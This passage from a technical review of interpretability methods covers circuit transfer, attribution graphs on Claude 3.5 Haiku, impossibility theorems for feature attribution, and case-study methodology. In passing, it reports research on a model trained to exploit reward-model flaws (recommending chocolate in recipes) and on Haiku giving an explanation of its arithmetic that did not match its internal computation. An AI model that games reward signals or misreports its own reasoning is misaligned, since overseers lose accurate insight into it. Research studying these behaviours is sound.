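The results were weaker within a single task. For the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction, the clusters separated the two variants well: 100% of the indirect-object examples and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding examples landed in a cluster dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. But the resulting circuits divided cleanly between the variants in only four of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than splitting the data at random. The researchers also had to tell the method how many variants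 to look for within a task, a number they wouldn't know for a new dataset. They treat the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms, which seems right.

### Circuits for single prompts

Another way to avoid the average is to find a circuit for each prompt and then compare the circuits. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called ACC++, which needs one run of the model and no corrupted prompt.

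ACC++ explains why an attention head looks from one token, $d$, to another, $s$. The head computes a score from the model's internal vectors at the two tokens, $x_d$ and $x_s$, and a fixed matrix $\Omega$. A standard decomposition splits that score into a sum:

$$x_d^\top\, \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_d^\top u_k)(v_k^\top x_s).$$

Each term is large when $x_d$ contains the pattern $u_k$ and $x_s$ contains its partner, $v_k$. A signal is the part of one earlier component's output that lies along one of these patterns. ACC++ removes signals in order of their influence on the head's attention, strongest first, until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become connections in the circuit. The method repeats this process for the heads that sent them, working backwards through the model. Circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 had 154 connections on average.

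Franco and colleagues traced circuits for indirect-object prompts in two name orders and 15 wordings, then grouped the circuits by the connections and signals they shared. In GPT-2, the circuits formed two distinct groups, depending on whether the prompt named the recipient or the giver first. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups based on wording. Because the grouping differed between models, a researcher couldn't have known in advance which feature of the prompt would separate the circuits.

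The signals also suggest how the circuits for the two name orders differ. One head in GPT-2 copies the recipient's name to the output in both orders, but it receives very different signals in each. When the giver comes first, several earlier heads mark the recipient as the second item in a pair. When the recipient comes first, that cue isn't available, and the head receives more general cues about parallel structure. A list of components would include the head in both circuits without showing this difference. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits for prompts in four languages also shared components, but some signals were specific to one language.

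These descriptions are less certain than the grouping. A language model wrote them, and only 63% of the GPT-2 signals had a description that fitted the signal's strongest examples significantly better than random text. The grouping is also limited, because it compares what the circuits contain. Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one group would work on another group's prompts.

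### Seventy-five circuits, one computation

That omission matters because of the results in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which kept the task and the form of the prompt fixed and changed only how common the words were. In each prompt, five words are followed by a target word, ten distractors and the same five words again, and the model has to produce the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands or, in a control condition, from all four. The researchers found the circuits with ACDC, which goes through the model's connections and removes each one whose removal barely changes the output. They ran it on five Pythia models under five conditions, with three fresh samples of words per condition, which produced 75 circuits.

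At first the circuits seemed to specialize by band. Circuits from the same band overlapped more than those from different bands in all five models. The gap was small (0.013 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1) but statistically reliable. In the four models above 70 million parameters, circuits for rare words were also larger. They worked better on common words than the circuits for common words did on rare ones.

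Further tests suggested the opposite. The researchers started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one condition. In Pythia-1.4b, the additions raised accuracy by 0.756 on the condition they came from and by 0.733 on the others, 97% as much. In the other models, the figure was 81% to 96%. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by at most 0.03. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

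The circuits also varied even among samples from the same band. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of the connections recurred in all three samples, yet the circuits worked equally well on one another's test prompts. Finally, the researchers took the model's internal activations at the last token of one prompt and inserted them into another. In the models with more than 70 million parameters, the answer followed the inserted activations at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. This test is the most convincing of the set because it doesn't depend on any circuit.

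Bayat Makou and colleagues call the mismatch phantom specialization. They attribute it to the model having several routes that can do the same job, of which ACDC keeps only some. A small difference in wording can change which routes ACDC keeps, even when the model solves the task in the same way.

The usual way of testing circuits can hide this by making an incomplete circuit look almost complete. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a component if the circuit contains at least one of them. Testing the connections common to all five conditions this way gave accuracy 22 to 85 percentage points higher than keeping only those connections.

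### The positive control and its limits

A study that finds no difference between mechanisms has to show that it could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten tiny models on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, switching off attention heads damaged copying but not the memorized answers, and switching off MLP blocks did the opposite. The researchers therefore knew, before they searched for any circuit, that the two rules used different parts of these six models.

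The same procedure detected the difference in all six models. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79 and worked on one another's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other (their effect was −6% of the gain on their own rule).

This shows that the procedure doesn't find the same mechanism in every case. But the case is easy because the two rules rely on different kinds of component. Two mechanisms in a large pretrained model might share most of their heads and differ in the signals they send, as Franco and colleagues describe. ACDC as used here also keeps or removes a connection at all token positions together, so it can't distinguish two mechanisms that use the same connection at different positions.

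Each circuit also kept a small advantage, 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy, on the band where the researchers had found it. They attribute this to their method of ablation, because the advantage nearly vanished when they set the removed connections to zero instead. That result is weak evidence on its own, since zeroing left the larger models close to chance, with little accuracy to compare. However, replacing the removed values with averages also left no significant advantage. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results, with 94% to 99% of the gain carrying over between bands. The circuits for rare words were not consistently larger in that study, so the difference in size seems specific to the copying task.

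### Overlap and transfer

Low overlap between two circuits has at least two possible causes. A model may have two routes that each solve both variant A and variant B, and the search may happen to keep the first route for A and the second for B. The circuits then share no connections, but each works on the other variant. Alternatively, the first route may work only for A and the second only for B, in which case neither circuit works on the other variant. The overlap is zero in both cases, so only the transfer test can distinguish them.

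The two causes can even operate on identical data. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) repeatedly searched GPT-2 for indirect-object circuits and penalized the search for reusing connections. Two of the circuits they found, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, shared only 96, yet both gave the right name every time.

The next table shows overlap alongside transfer. Overlap is the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. It depends on the search method and the size of the circuits, so small differences between rows mean little.

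| Circuits compared | Overlap | Does each work for the other's prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Two for the same indirect-object prompts (Chen and colleagues) | 0.04 | Yes |
| Copying and memorized answers (Bayat Makou and colleagues) | 0.21 | No |
| Rare and common words, Pythia-1.4b (Bayat Makou and colleagues) | 0.37 | Largely |
| Task variants that failed both ways (Rai and colleagues) | 0.45 | No |
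| Task variants that transferred both ways (Rai and colleagues) | 0.54 | Yes |

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found that the choice of search method affected circuit overlap more than the choice of task did. Circuits found by two methods for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while circuits found by one method for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

How well a circuit transfers between two tasks can differ by direction, which a single overlap figure doesn't capture. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming a word's category with one for naming a capital's country. The circuits shared 58% of their components, but the category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, while the country circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. The category circuit was much larger, and a larger circuit is more likely to contain the components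 another task requires.

A circuit can also score well because of how it is tested. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested a known indirect-object circuit from GPT-2 on prompts that repeat both names. The circuit was thought to work by discarding the repeated name, so it should have failed. Instead, its logit difference was 1.3 times the full model's, and 2.6 times when the recipient's name appeared three times. The ablation had cut off the paths through which the recipient's name could also be detected as repeated, so the circuit discarded only the giver's name. A score far above 1 therefore suggests that the circuit is not doing what the model does.

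A circuit's failure to transfer doesn't prove that the variants use separate mechanisms either. The addition circuit failed on entity binding, but the mixed circuit, which was the same size, worked on both. The failure shows that this set of connections is not enough for the other variant, but another equally good set might be. To make a stronger case for separate mechanisms, a researcher would need to find several circuits for each variant and show that they all fail on the other.

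### Where the studies conflict

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the frequency of the words but not the structure of the prompt, while Rai and colleagues mostly changed the structure. A model could easily copy rare and common words in the same way and still use different mechanisms for the first and the eighth box in a list. The two studies agree on the most similar task, where all nine of Rai and colleagues' sequence-completion pairs transferred both ways.

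The transfer tests also give some support to Franco and colleagues' two groups of GPT-2 circuits. Rai and colleagues tested seven pairs of indirect-object variants in GPT-2, and none transferred both ways, including a pair that differed only in name order. Name order also mattered in Chen and colleagues' experiments. A circuit of just three connections answered 87% of indirect-object prompts correctly, and when they barred the search from using those three, it could no longer find a good circuit for the whole task. It could still find one for each name order separately, so the three connections looked essential only because the dataset pooled both orders.

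Studies disagree about whether circuits for one task have a common core. Bayat Makou and colleagues found one that accounted for nearly all of the circuits' performance. Chen and colleagues found that 20 circuits for the indirect-object task had only 11 connections in common, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one. Part of the difference comes from the search method. Chen and colleagues penalized overlap, although even without the penalty the circuits shared only 20 connections. When they used ACDC with a similar form of ablation, the circuits shared 174 of 608. Some of the variety also comes from setting a low standard for the circuits. Chen and colleagues mostly required a circuit only to give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. With another search method, requiring it to reproduce the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary raised the lowest overlap between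 circuits from 0.06 to 0.34.

The answer also depends on how finely the researcher divides the model. For six tasks and five models, Li and Subramani took the top-scoring 10% of components for each example as its circuit and compared them with the components that recurred in at least half of the examples. Typically, 88.6% of an example's circuit belonged to this common set. This overlap is weak evidence that each task has its own mechanism, because removing a different task's common set did almost as much damage as removing the task's own, with a difference of only 0.7 percentage points. When they analyzed individual neurons inside the MLP blocks instead, the circuits were much more specific to their task, but only 3.9% of an example's circuit belonged to the common set, so examples of the same task can look unrelated at this level.

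### Answers of one token

All of these studies use short answers with a known correct token. Rai and colleagues limited addition to sums that Llama represents as one token, and the answers in the other tasks are a name, an object or a verb form. Knowing the correct token lets researchers define the metric $m$ and, for most of the methods, construct a corrupted prompt with a different right answer. The models are also small, with at most about 8 billion parameters.

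A paragraph of advice from the hospital's model has neither. The auditor could look for a point where one token determines whether the advice is "scan" or "no scan", and compare the circuits for older and younger patients there. But the notes would differ in length and wording, making matching pairs hard to build, and the result would cover only that choice. A scalarizer could replace $m$ for the whole answer, but the circuit would then also depend on how the scalarizer measures change.

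## What a case study of one prompt can and cannot establish

Circuit studies average over or compare many prompts, whereas in a case study researchers examine a single prompt in depth to find out how the model arrived at one output. The best-known examples come from two papers that Anthropic published in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) presents a method for mapping a model's internal steps on one prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies that method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic.

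### What follows from one case

| Claim | Can one case establish it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism occurs at least once | Yes | One verified instance is enough |
| A universal claim is false | Yes | One counterexample refutes "always" or "never" |
| A hypothesis deserves testing | Yes | The case shows that it can be true and what to look for |
| The mechanism is common | No | One case gives no count of the cases without it |
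| The mechanism is absent elsewhere | No | Nobody has looked elsewhere |
| It is the only mechanism at work | No | Finding one cause doesn't exclude others |
| The case is typical | No | "Typical" compares the case with others |

The three positive answers assume that the researchers have described the case correctly. A counterexample refutes only claims that allow no exceptions. Suppose someone claims that a model can always explain how it did a sum. Lindsey and colleagues had Haiku add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Their analysis of its internal features found a different method, in which one path estimated the rough size of the sum and another determined that it ends in 5. If that analysis is right, the claim is false, but models may still usually explain their sums correctly.

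One case is weak evidence of how common a mechanism is, even if the researcher picks the prompt at random. A mechanism that occurs in 5% of prompts has a 5% chance of appearing in a single random prompt, so finding it there rules out only shares below 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. If the researcher kept trying prompts until one showed the mechanism, the finding shows only that the share is above zero.

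A case study cannot easily show that a mechanism is absent, even on the prompt studied, because the method may miss a mechanism that is there. Lindsey and colleagues write that if their method found no problem in a safety audit, they would treat that as only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram, made for one prompt, of the internal features that led to an output and how they influenced one another. The model's own neurons make poor building blocks for such a diagram, because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP blocks with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. If $x^{\ell}$ is the model's internal state at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and the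 imitated MLP output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\bigr), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero, and training determines the matrices $W$. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and every later one.

Swapping the model's MLP blocks for these features gives the replacement model, which only approximates the original. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a set of test prompts that excluded easy tokens. For Haiku, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token, and its normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%.

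To study one prompt, the researchers add error nodes that supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. They also hold fixed the model's attention patterns on that prompt, which determine the earlier tokens each token draws on. The adjusted version then produces exactly the same output as the original model. The error nodes guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two versions compute the answer in the same way.

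Fixing the attention patterns makes the direct influence of one feature on another a simple product. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and the connection from $s$ to $t$ has weight $w_{s \to t}$, the arrow between them has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

The values on the arrows into a feature add up to its total input before the threshold. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 from a "Texas" feature, 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 from a "say a capital" feature and 0.2 from an error node. Its total input is 2.5, and the graph explains all of it except the 0.2 from the error node, which nobody can interpret.

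Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a pruning step keeps only the nodes and arrows that most influence the output. It measures influence by adding up direct and indirect routes, as CAGE does for generated tokens. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes, with a drop of about 20% in the share of the behaviour explained. Finally, the researchers read text examples that activate each remaining feature, label the features and group similar ones by hand.

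### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it might use a memorized direct link between Dallas and Austin. In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals. The "Texas" and capital features then both promote "Austin". The graph also contains direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin".

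Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself. They suppressed one group of features at a time by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their normal values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" led Haiku to give answers that were not capitals.

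They then ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

The swap is stronger evidence than the suppressions. Damaging almost any important part of a model can make it give a wrong answer, but few explanations other than an intermediate step for the state predict this particular wrong answer. Together, the experiments are good evidence that Haiku used such a step on this prompt. They refute the claim that the model answers all questions of this kind from a memorized shortcut, but they don't show that it used no shortcut here. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the two-step route operates alongside the shortcut.

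The suppressions were unnaturally strong. They set features to negative activations, which never occur in normal use and are a larger change than switching the features off. Some swaps also required unusual strengths. To make Haiku produce a synonym of "small" instead of its opposite, the researchers set the synonym features to six times their normal activation. Such experiments show what the features can do at these strengths, which may be more than they did on the original prompt.

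### Planning a rhyme

In another case, Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line began. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise the line and only at its end choose a word that rhymed and made sense.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break changed the line so that it led naturally to "habit". Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" affected the last word only when done at the line break. When planned-word features for "rabbit" and "green" were added to a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended in the added word 70% of the time.

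This refutes the claim that the model always improvises its rhymes. The 70% shows that the model usually follows a plan if researchers give it one, but not how often it makes a plan on its own. Planned-word features appeared in about half of the poems the researchers examined, but Haiku may plan more often than that because the transcoder may lack features for some planned words. Assuming the method never detects a plan that isn't there, Haiku could have planned anywhere from about half of these poems, if the method detected every plan, to all of them, if it detected about half.

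### How well the graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more broadly by taking pairs of features and comparing the influence that the graph predicted with the measured effect of switching off the first feature on the second. The rank correlation was 0.72. This is good evidence that the graphs contain real information, but a single graph could still contain many errors. If both quantities were normally distributed, this correlation would mean that the graph put about one in four pairs of effects in the wrong order.

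A claim that one feature directly activates another is more reliable than a claim about a chain of features across the whole model. When the same change was made in the underlying model and in the adjusted replacement model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity about 0.8), though with a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

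Some of the agreement between graphs and experiments is also automatic. To change a feature, the researchers fix the outputs of a range of layers, which guarantees that direct effects within that range match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore consider changes in the model's actual output, such as the change to "Sacramento," the most important evidence.

### Selection of cases

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published examples as "existence proofs" and as a biased sample that reflects what their tools can detect.

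Suppose half of all prompts involve a simple mechanism and half a complicated one, and an explanation method succeeds on 40% of the simple ones and 10% of the complicated ones. It then succeeds on 25% of all prompts, but 80% of its successes involve simple mechanisms. A reader who saw only the successes would think that language models are much simpler than they are. Publishing more successes wouldn't help, because they would be selected in the same way.

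Anthropic's announcement of the papers describes the tasks less carefully, as "representative of ten crucial model behaviors". A task can be a good example of a behaviour, such as planning, even if the model usually produces that behaviour through a different mechanism.

Selection matters less, but still somewhat, for the claim that a mechanism occurs at least once. A researcher who examines many prompts can expect to find a few convincing but false explanations by chance. Testing each explanation with new experiments reduces this risk. Lindsey and colleagues tried to run their validation experiments only after picking the cases, and they fixed the labels and groups of features before measuring the effects.

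### Artefacts of the method

An explanation can also reflect the biases of the method that produced it. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, studied this by training classifiers on randomly labelled sequences of 20 tokens, such as random mixtures of full stops and commas. The models could only guess, so no position or token should have mattered consistently. The researchers then recorded which token each of six attribution methods ranked highest.

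On the mixtures of full stops and commas, with the 2024 model ModernBERT, the plain gradient was strongly biased towards the start of the sequence. Integrated Gradients was more balanced across positions but biased towards full stops over commas. A statistical test ruled out random noise as the explanation for every combination of model, method and dataset. The biases depend on the model and the random starting point of its training, as well as the attribution method.

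This bias is a particular problem for a case study because the analyst can only discover it by running the method on many inputs. With 20 positions, an unbiased method would rank the first token highest in 5% of these random sequences. If a method does so in 30% of them, a single heat map that ranks the first token highest is weak evidence that the token mattered. Kamp and colleagues tested two small classifiers, so their figures don't apply directly to generative models or to attribution graphs.

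Attribution graphs can also leave out part of the mechanism behind a response. Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, it can't explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. Asked to pick the year World War II ended from three options, Haiku correctly chose B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature active on the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified that option as correct. Error nodes can also hide parts of the mechanism. In a request for malicious code with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

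The transcoder can also simplify a computation in ways that the model does not. On a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features repeatedly reinforcing each other. The cross-layer version merged the repeated steps, which made the graph easier to read but hid the reinforcement. If the model does use this repeated reinforcement, the simpler graph is wrong about the mechanism even though it gives the right output.

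### Simplification by hand

Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, which the published diagrams reduce to a handful of labelled boxes. Lindsey and colleagues call these diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping of nodes, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed.

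A feature's label can be wrong even in arithmetic, where researchers can check every possible input. Ameisen and colleagues first thought that one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They caught the mistake by plotting the feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, a check that has no equivalent for a feature labelled "harmful request".

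Grouping can also make different computations look alike. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them, although a diagram for each prompt could have contained a box labelled "say 'during'". Similarly, in the diagrams, Haiku's circuits for giving the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese share boxes of multilingual features. Of the 27 features in those boxes, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three pruned graphs.

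### Several explanations for one case

An experiment can confirm an explanation without ruling out others. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit the flaws of reward models, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". Suppressing its features about reward-model flaws changed the answer to "vegetables", which seems to show that the model answered "Chocolate" to exploit one of those flaws. But in the graph, these features had only a weak effect, and stronger paths ran directly from ordinary cooking features to "chocolate", as if training had simply taught the model to mention chocolate in recipes. When several paths contribute to the same answer, removing a weak one can be enough to change it.

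A case study is therefore more convincing if the researchers name the main rival explanations and run an experiment that can distinguish between them. There can be many rivals, as shown by the circuits that gave the same answers but shared almost no connections.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that any complete and linear feature attribution method can produce identical scores for models that behave very differently. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

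The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output would change if one feature changed a little. Suppose two models each take a single input, with a current value of 1 and a baseline of 0. Model A is $f(x) = x$. Model B rises from 0 to 1.5 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls with a slope of −1, so it also equals 1 at $x = 1$. Both models give the feature a score of 1 − 0 = 1. Raising the input to 1.1 increases A's output to 1.1 but lowers B's to 0.9, so the user can't tell from the score which way the output would move.

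Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs always exist if the class of possible models is rich enough and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest. The class must contain functions that behave in any given way near the input and are simple and piecewise linear elsewhere, a condition that ordinary neural networks meet. Then, for any score and any local behaviour, some model in the class has both.

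They state the consequence in terms of a test that uses only the scores to decide between two behaviours, such as rising and falling. Its specificity is the lowest probability with which it recognises a rising model, and its sensitivity is the lowest probability with which it recognises a falling one. The theorem is

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

If the test is guaranteed to recognise rising models at least 80% of the time, its guaranteed rate for falling models can't be higher than 20%. A user who ignored the scores and answered "rising" at random 80% of the time would do just as well.

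The theorem thus shows that, across a rich class of models, complete and linear scores alone are not guaranteed to reveal local behaviour. It doesn't show that these scores are always wrong, or that they fail to divide up the difference from the baseline. If the user knows that the model is linear, the scores reveal its behaviour. The plain gradient is also reliable for small enough changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether real models have enough structure for the scores to work in practice, using networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing on the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on the images.

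They didn't test text, and the theorem doesn't directly cover a word that can only be present or absent, because its proof needs features with more than a few values. However, the film review "not bad" shows a similar mismatch. The Shapley value of "bad" is slightly negative, even though deleting the word makes a positive label less likely.

The alternative is to change the feature and run the model again. Suppose the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the feature, and the user wants to know whether it changes by at least $\varepsilon$ when the feature moves by up to $\delta$. With $n$ random trials, a simple test never raises a false alarm and detects a real change with a probability of at least

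$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

For $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five trials give 92%. Testing ten features jointly takes about 20,000 trials, so this approach quickly needs a lot of computation. The experiments on Haiku apply the same principle on a small scale, using the graph to find features that may matter and then changing them to test whether they do.

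*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Two features that carry nearly the same information can swap ranks when the model is retrained, so a case study of one trained model may not apply to the next version.

### Single patients and groups

Psychologists who study brain damage have argued since the 1980s about whether to study patients one at a time, as *The case for single-patient studies* (Caramazza and McCloskey, 1988) recommends, or in groups. The main objection to groups is that their members may have different impairments, so the average may describe few or none of them. Testing every patient thoroughly would reveal the differences, but McCloskey later asked what purpose the average would then serve.

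A single patient can also refute a theory. Some researchers held that a general difficulty with speech sounds causes acquired phonological dyslexia, a condition in which people with brain damage struggle to read invented words. *On the use of Different Methodologies in Cognitive Neuropsychology* (Nickels, Howard and Best, 2012) cites a patient, H.B., who had this difficulty severely but read invented words normally. The difficulty therefore doesn't always cause the reading problem. An earlier group study had found that the two went together, but it had selected people who already had reading problems, so it could not have included H.B.

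Zurif, Gardner and Brownell (1989), in *The case against the case against group studies*, rejected the view that only studies of single patients allow conclusions about the normal mind. Some theories also make predictions that no single patient can test, such as that patients who make more of one kind of error also make more of another.

Single cases can mislead too. Some patients who have trouble naming pictures mostly produce words with a related meaning, while others mostly produce non-words. Studied one at a time, these patients seem to have two different impairments. *Case series investigations in cognitive neuropsychology* (Schwartz and Dell, 2010) describes a study of 21 patients that suggested a simpler explanation, that much of the difference was due to severity. Patients with mild problems mostly produced related words, and those with severe problems produced many non-words. A larger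 study then found patients who named pictures poorly but produced far fewer non-words than their severity predicted, and the researchers revised their theory.

In what Schwartz and Dell call a case series, researchers give every patient the same tests, keep the individual results and try to explain how they vary. Nickels and colleagues also favour using both case series and single-case studies, but warn that an exceptional patient may only have had a bad day or used an unusual strategy, so the result has to be repeatable.

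The dispute is largely about when averaging is legitimate. According to *Double jeopardy in inferring cognitive processes*, everyone must use the same mental operations. Suppose people search their memory one item at a time, some taking 30 milliseconds per item and others 50. The average of 40 describes the same process at a typical speed. But if half the people take 40 milliseconds per item and the other half check all items at once, the average of 20 milliseconds per item describes neither group's process. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* makes a similar point about medical findings. People with mood disorders have higher levels of the hormone cortisol on average, but a study that followed 30 people found that the link between mood and cortisol differed greatly from person to person.

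The same condition applies to averages over prompts, as the mixed circuits for addition and entity binding show. Researchers can check it more easily in a language model than in patients, because they can make exactly the same change to the model on every prompt, while no two patients have the same brain damage. But a case study of Haiku applies to other models only if they work in the same way.

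### What a case report should state

A good report of a case study begins with how the researchers chose the prompt. They may have drawn it at random, picked it because users had complained about the output, or kept it because its graph was easy to read.

A case study should also state how many similar cases the researchers tried and how many failed. The overall figure of a quarter is useful, but a reader of the Dallas example would also want to know how many other two-step questions the researchers tried and how often they found an intermediate step. The study should also explain the failures, because a graph full of error nodes gives no information about the mechanism, while a clear graph without the expected step is evidence against that step.

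A case study should list every intervention, including those that had no effect, with the features, layers and strengths used. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes effects look stronger than an arbitrary choice of layers would. Changing randomly chosen features by the same amount would show how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model in any way. If the answer is sampled, a single run before and after the change isn't enough, because answers can differ between runs even without the change.

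Researchers should say, before running the experiments, what result would refute their explanation. In the Dallas example, the two-step account would have been in doubt if Haiku had still answered "Austin" after the swap from Texas to California, or had answered with something unrelated to California. In the couplet example, the planning account would have failed if suppressing "rabbit" at the line break had changed the last word no more often than suppressing random features there.

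## Dataset-level explanations without classes

A case study can show that a mechanism occurs, but an auditor usually wants to know what drives a model's answers in general. Without class labels or matching word positions, the auditor needs another way to compare open-ended cases. Researchers have used four methods: coding the answers for one property, grouping cases by the evidence behind them, describing prompts by shared concepts, and looking for connections inside the model that are the same for every prompt.

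### Coding answers for one property

The simplest approach is to choose a property that an answer either has or lacks, such as refusing a request, citing a source or recommending a scan. A person or a program then labels each answer 1 or 0 for that property. The analyst can use these labels as classes in any class-based method and average the results over prompts.

Coding errors pass into the explanation. Let $p$ be the true share of answers with the property, $a$ the share of these that the coder recognises, and $b$ the share of other answers that the coder counts by mistake. The measured share is

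$$q = a\,p + b\,(1-p).$$

Suppose $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.05$, and removing the cough from a patient's notes lowers the true share of scan recommendations from 60% to 30%. The measured shares are 56% and 30.5%, so the measured effect is 25.5 percentage points instead of 30.

Errors that differ between groups are worse, because they can create a false effect. Suppose the model recommends a scan to 60% of both younger and older patients, but the coder recognises 95% of the recommendations to younger patients and only 75% of those to older patients, perhaps because the responses to older patients contain more caveats. The measured shares are then 57% and 45%, so age seems to affect the recommendation when it doesn't. The auditor has to check a random sample of codes from each group by hand to catch this.

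Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, coded both answers and explanations. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 responses, and when they swapped the candidates' genders, it still chose the woman in 70%. They used GPT-4o to code the explanations, and it found no mention of gender in any of them. The researchers checked 20 of these codings by hand and found no mistakes, which allows an error rate of up to about 14% at 95% confidence. They discarded refusals and sampled again, so the 74% describes only the responses that made a choice.

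### Grouping cases by similar evidence

An analyst who doesn't want to choose a property in advance can explain many cases first and then group those with similar explanations. Clustering circuits before averaging them is one example. In 2022, Yin and Neubig used this approach to study GPT-2's choice of words. They compared a target word, such as "he", with each of 10,000 foils. For each foil, they computed contrastive explanations on the same 500 sentences and joined the scores into one long list. Two foils have similar lists if the same context words favoured the target over each of them. Yin and Neubig then used the k-means algorithm to cluster the foils by their lists. Because every list covered the same sentences, they didn't have to match words across different prompts.

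One cluster for "he" contained "she", "her", "hers" and "herself", and one for "page" contained mostly plural nouns, such as "tabs" and "icons". The explanations within a cluster showed what evidence GPT-2 used. It often relied on names such as "Veronica" to choose a word's gender, and when it chose wrongly, a gender-neutral name had often influenced it. However, k-means returns clusters whether or not the model has distinct ways of choosing. One cluster for "five" contained "the", "in" and "not" as well as "1" and "2". The method also explains only the choice of the next word.

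Macar and colleagues grouped sentences from whole chains of thought. They asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job, using eight résumés on which its answers varied. Each résumé appeared under four names, stereotypically male or female and Black or White. For every résumé and name, they generated 500 reasoning traces, 16,000 in total, and resampled once from each sentence. They then sorted each résumé's sentences into 32 clusters by meaning, after replacing names and pronouns with neutral words. The effect of a cluster $C$ is the average change in the chance of a "yes" when the model writes one of its sentences:

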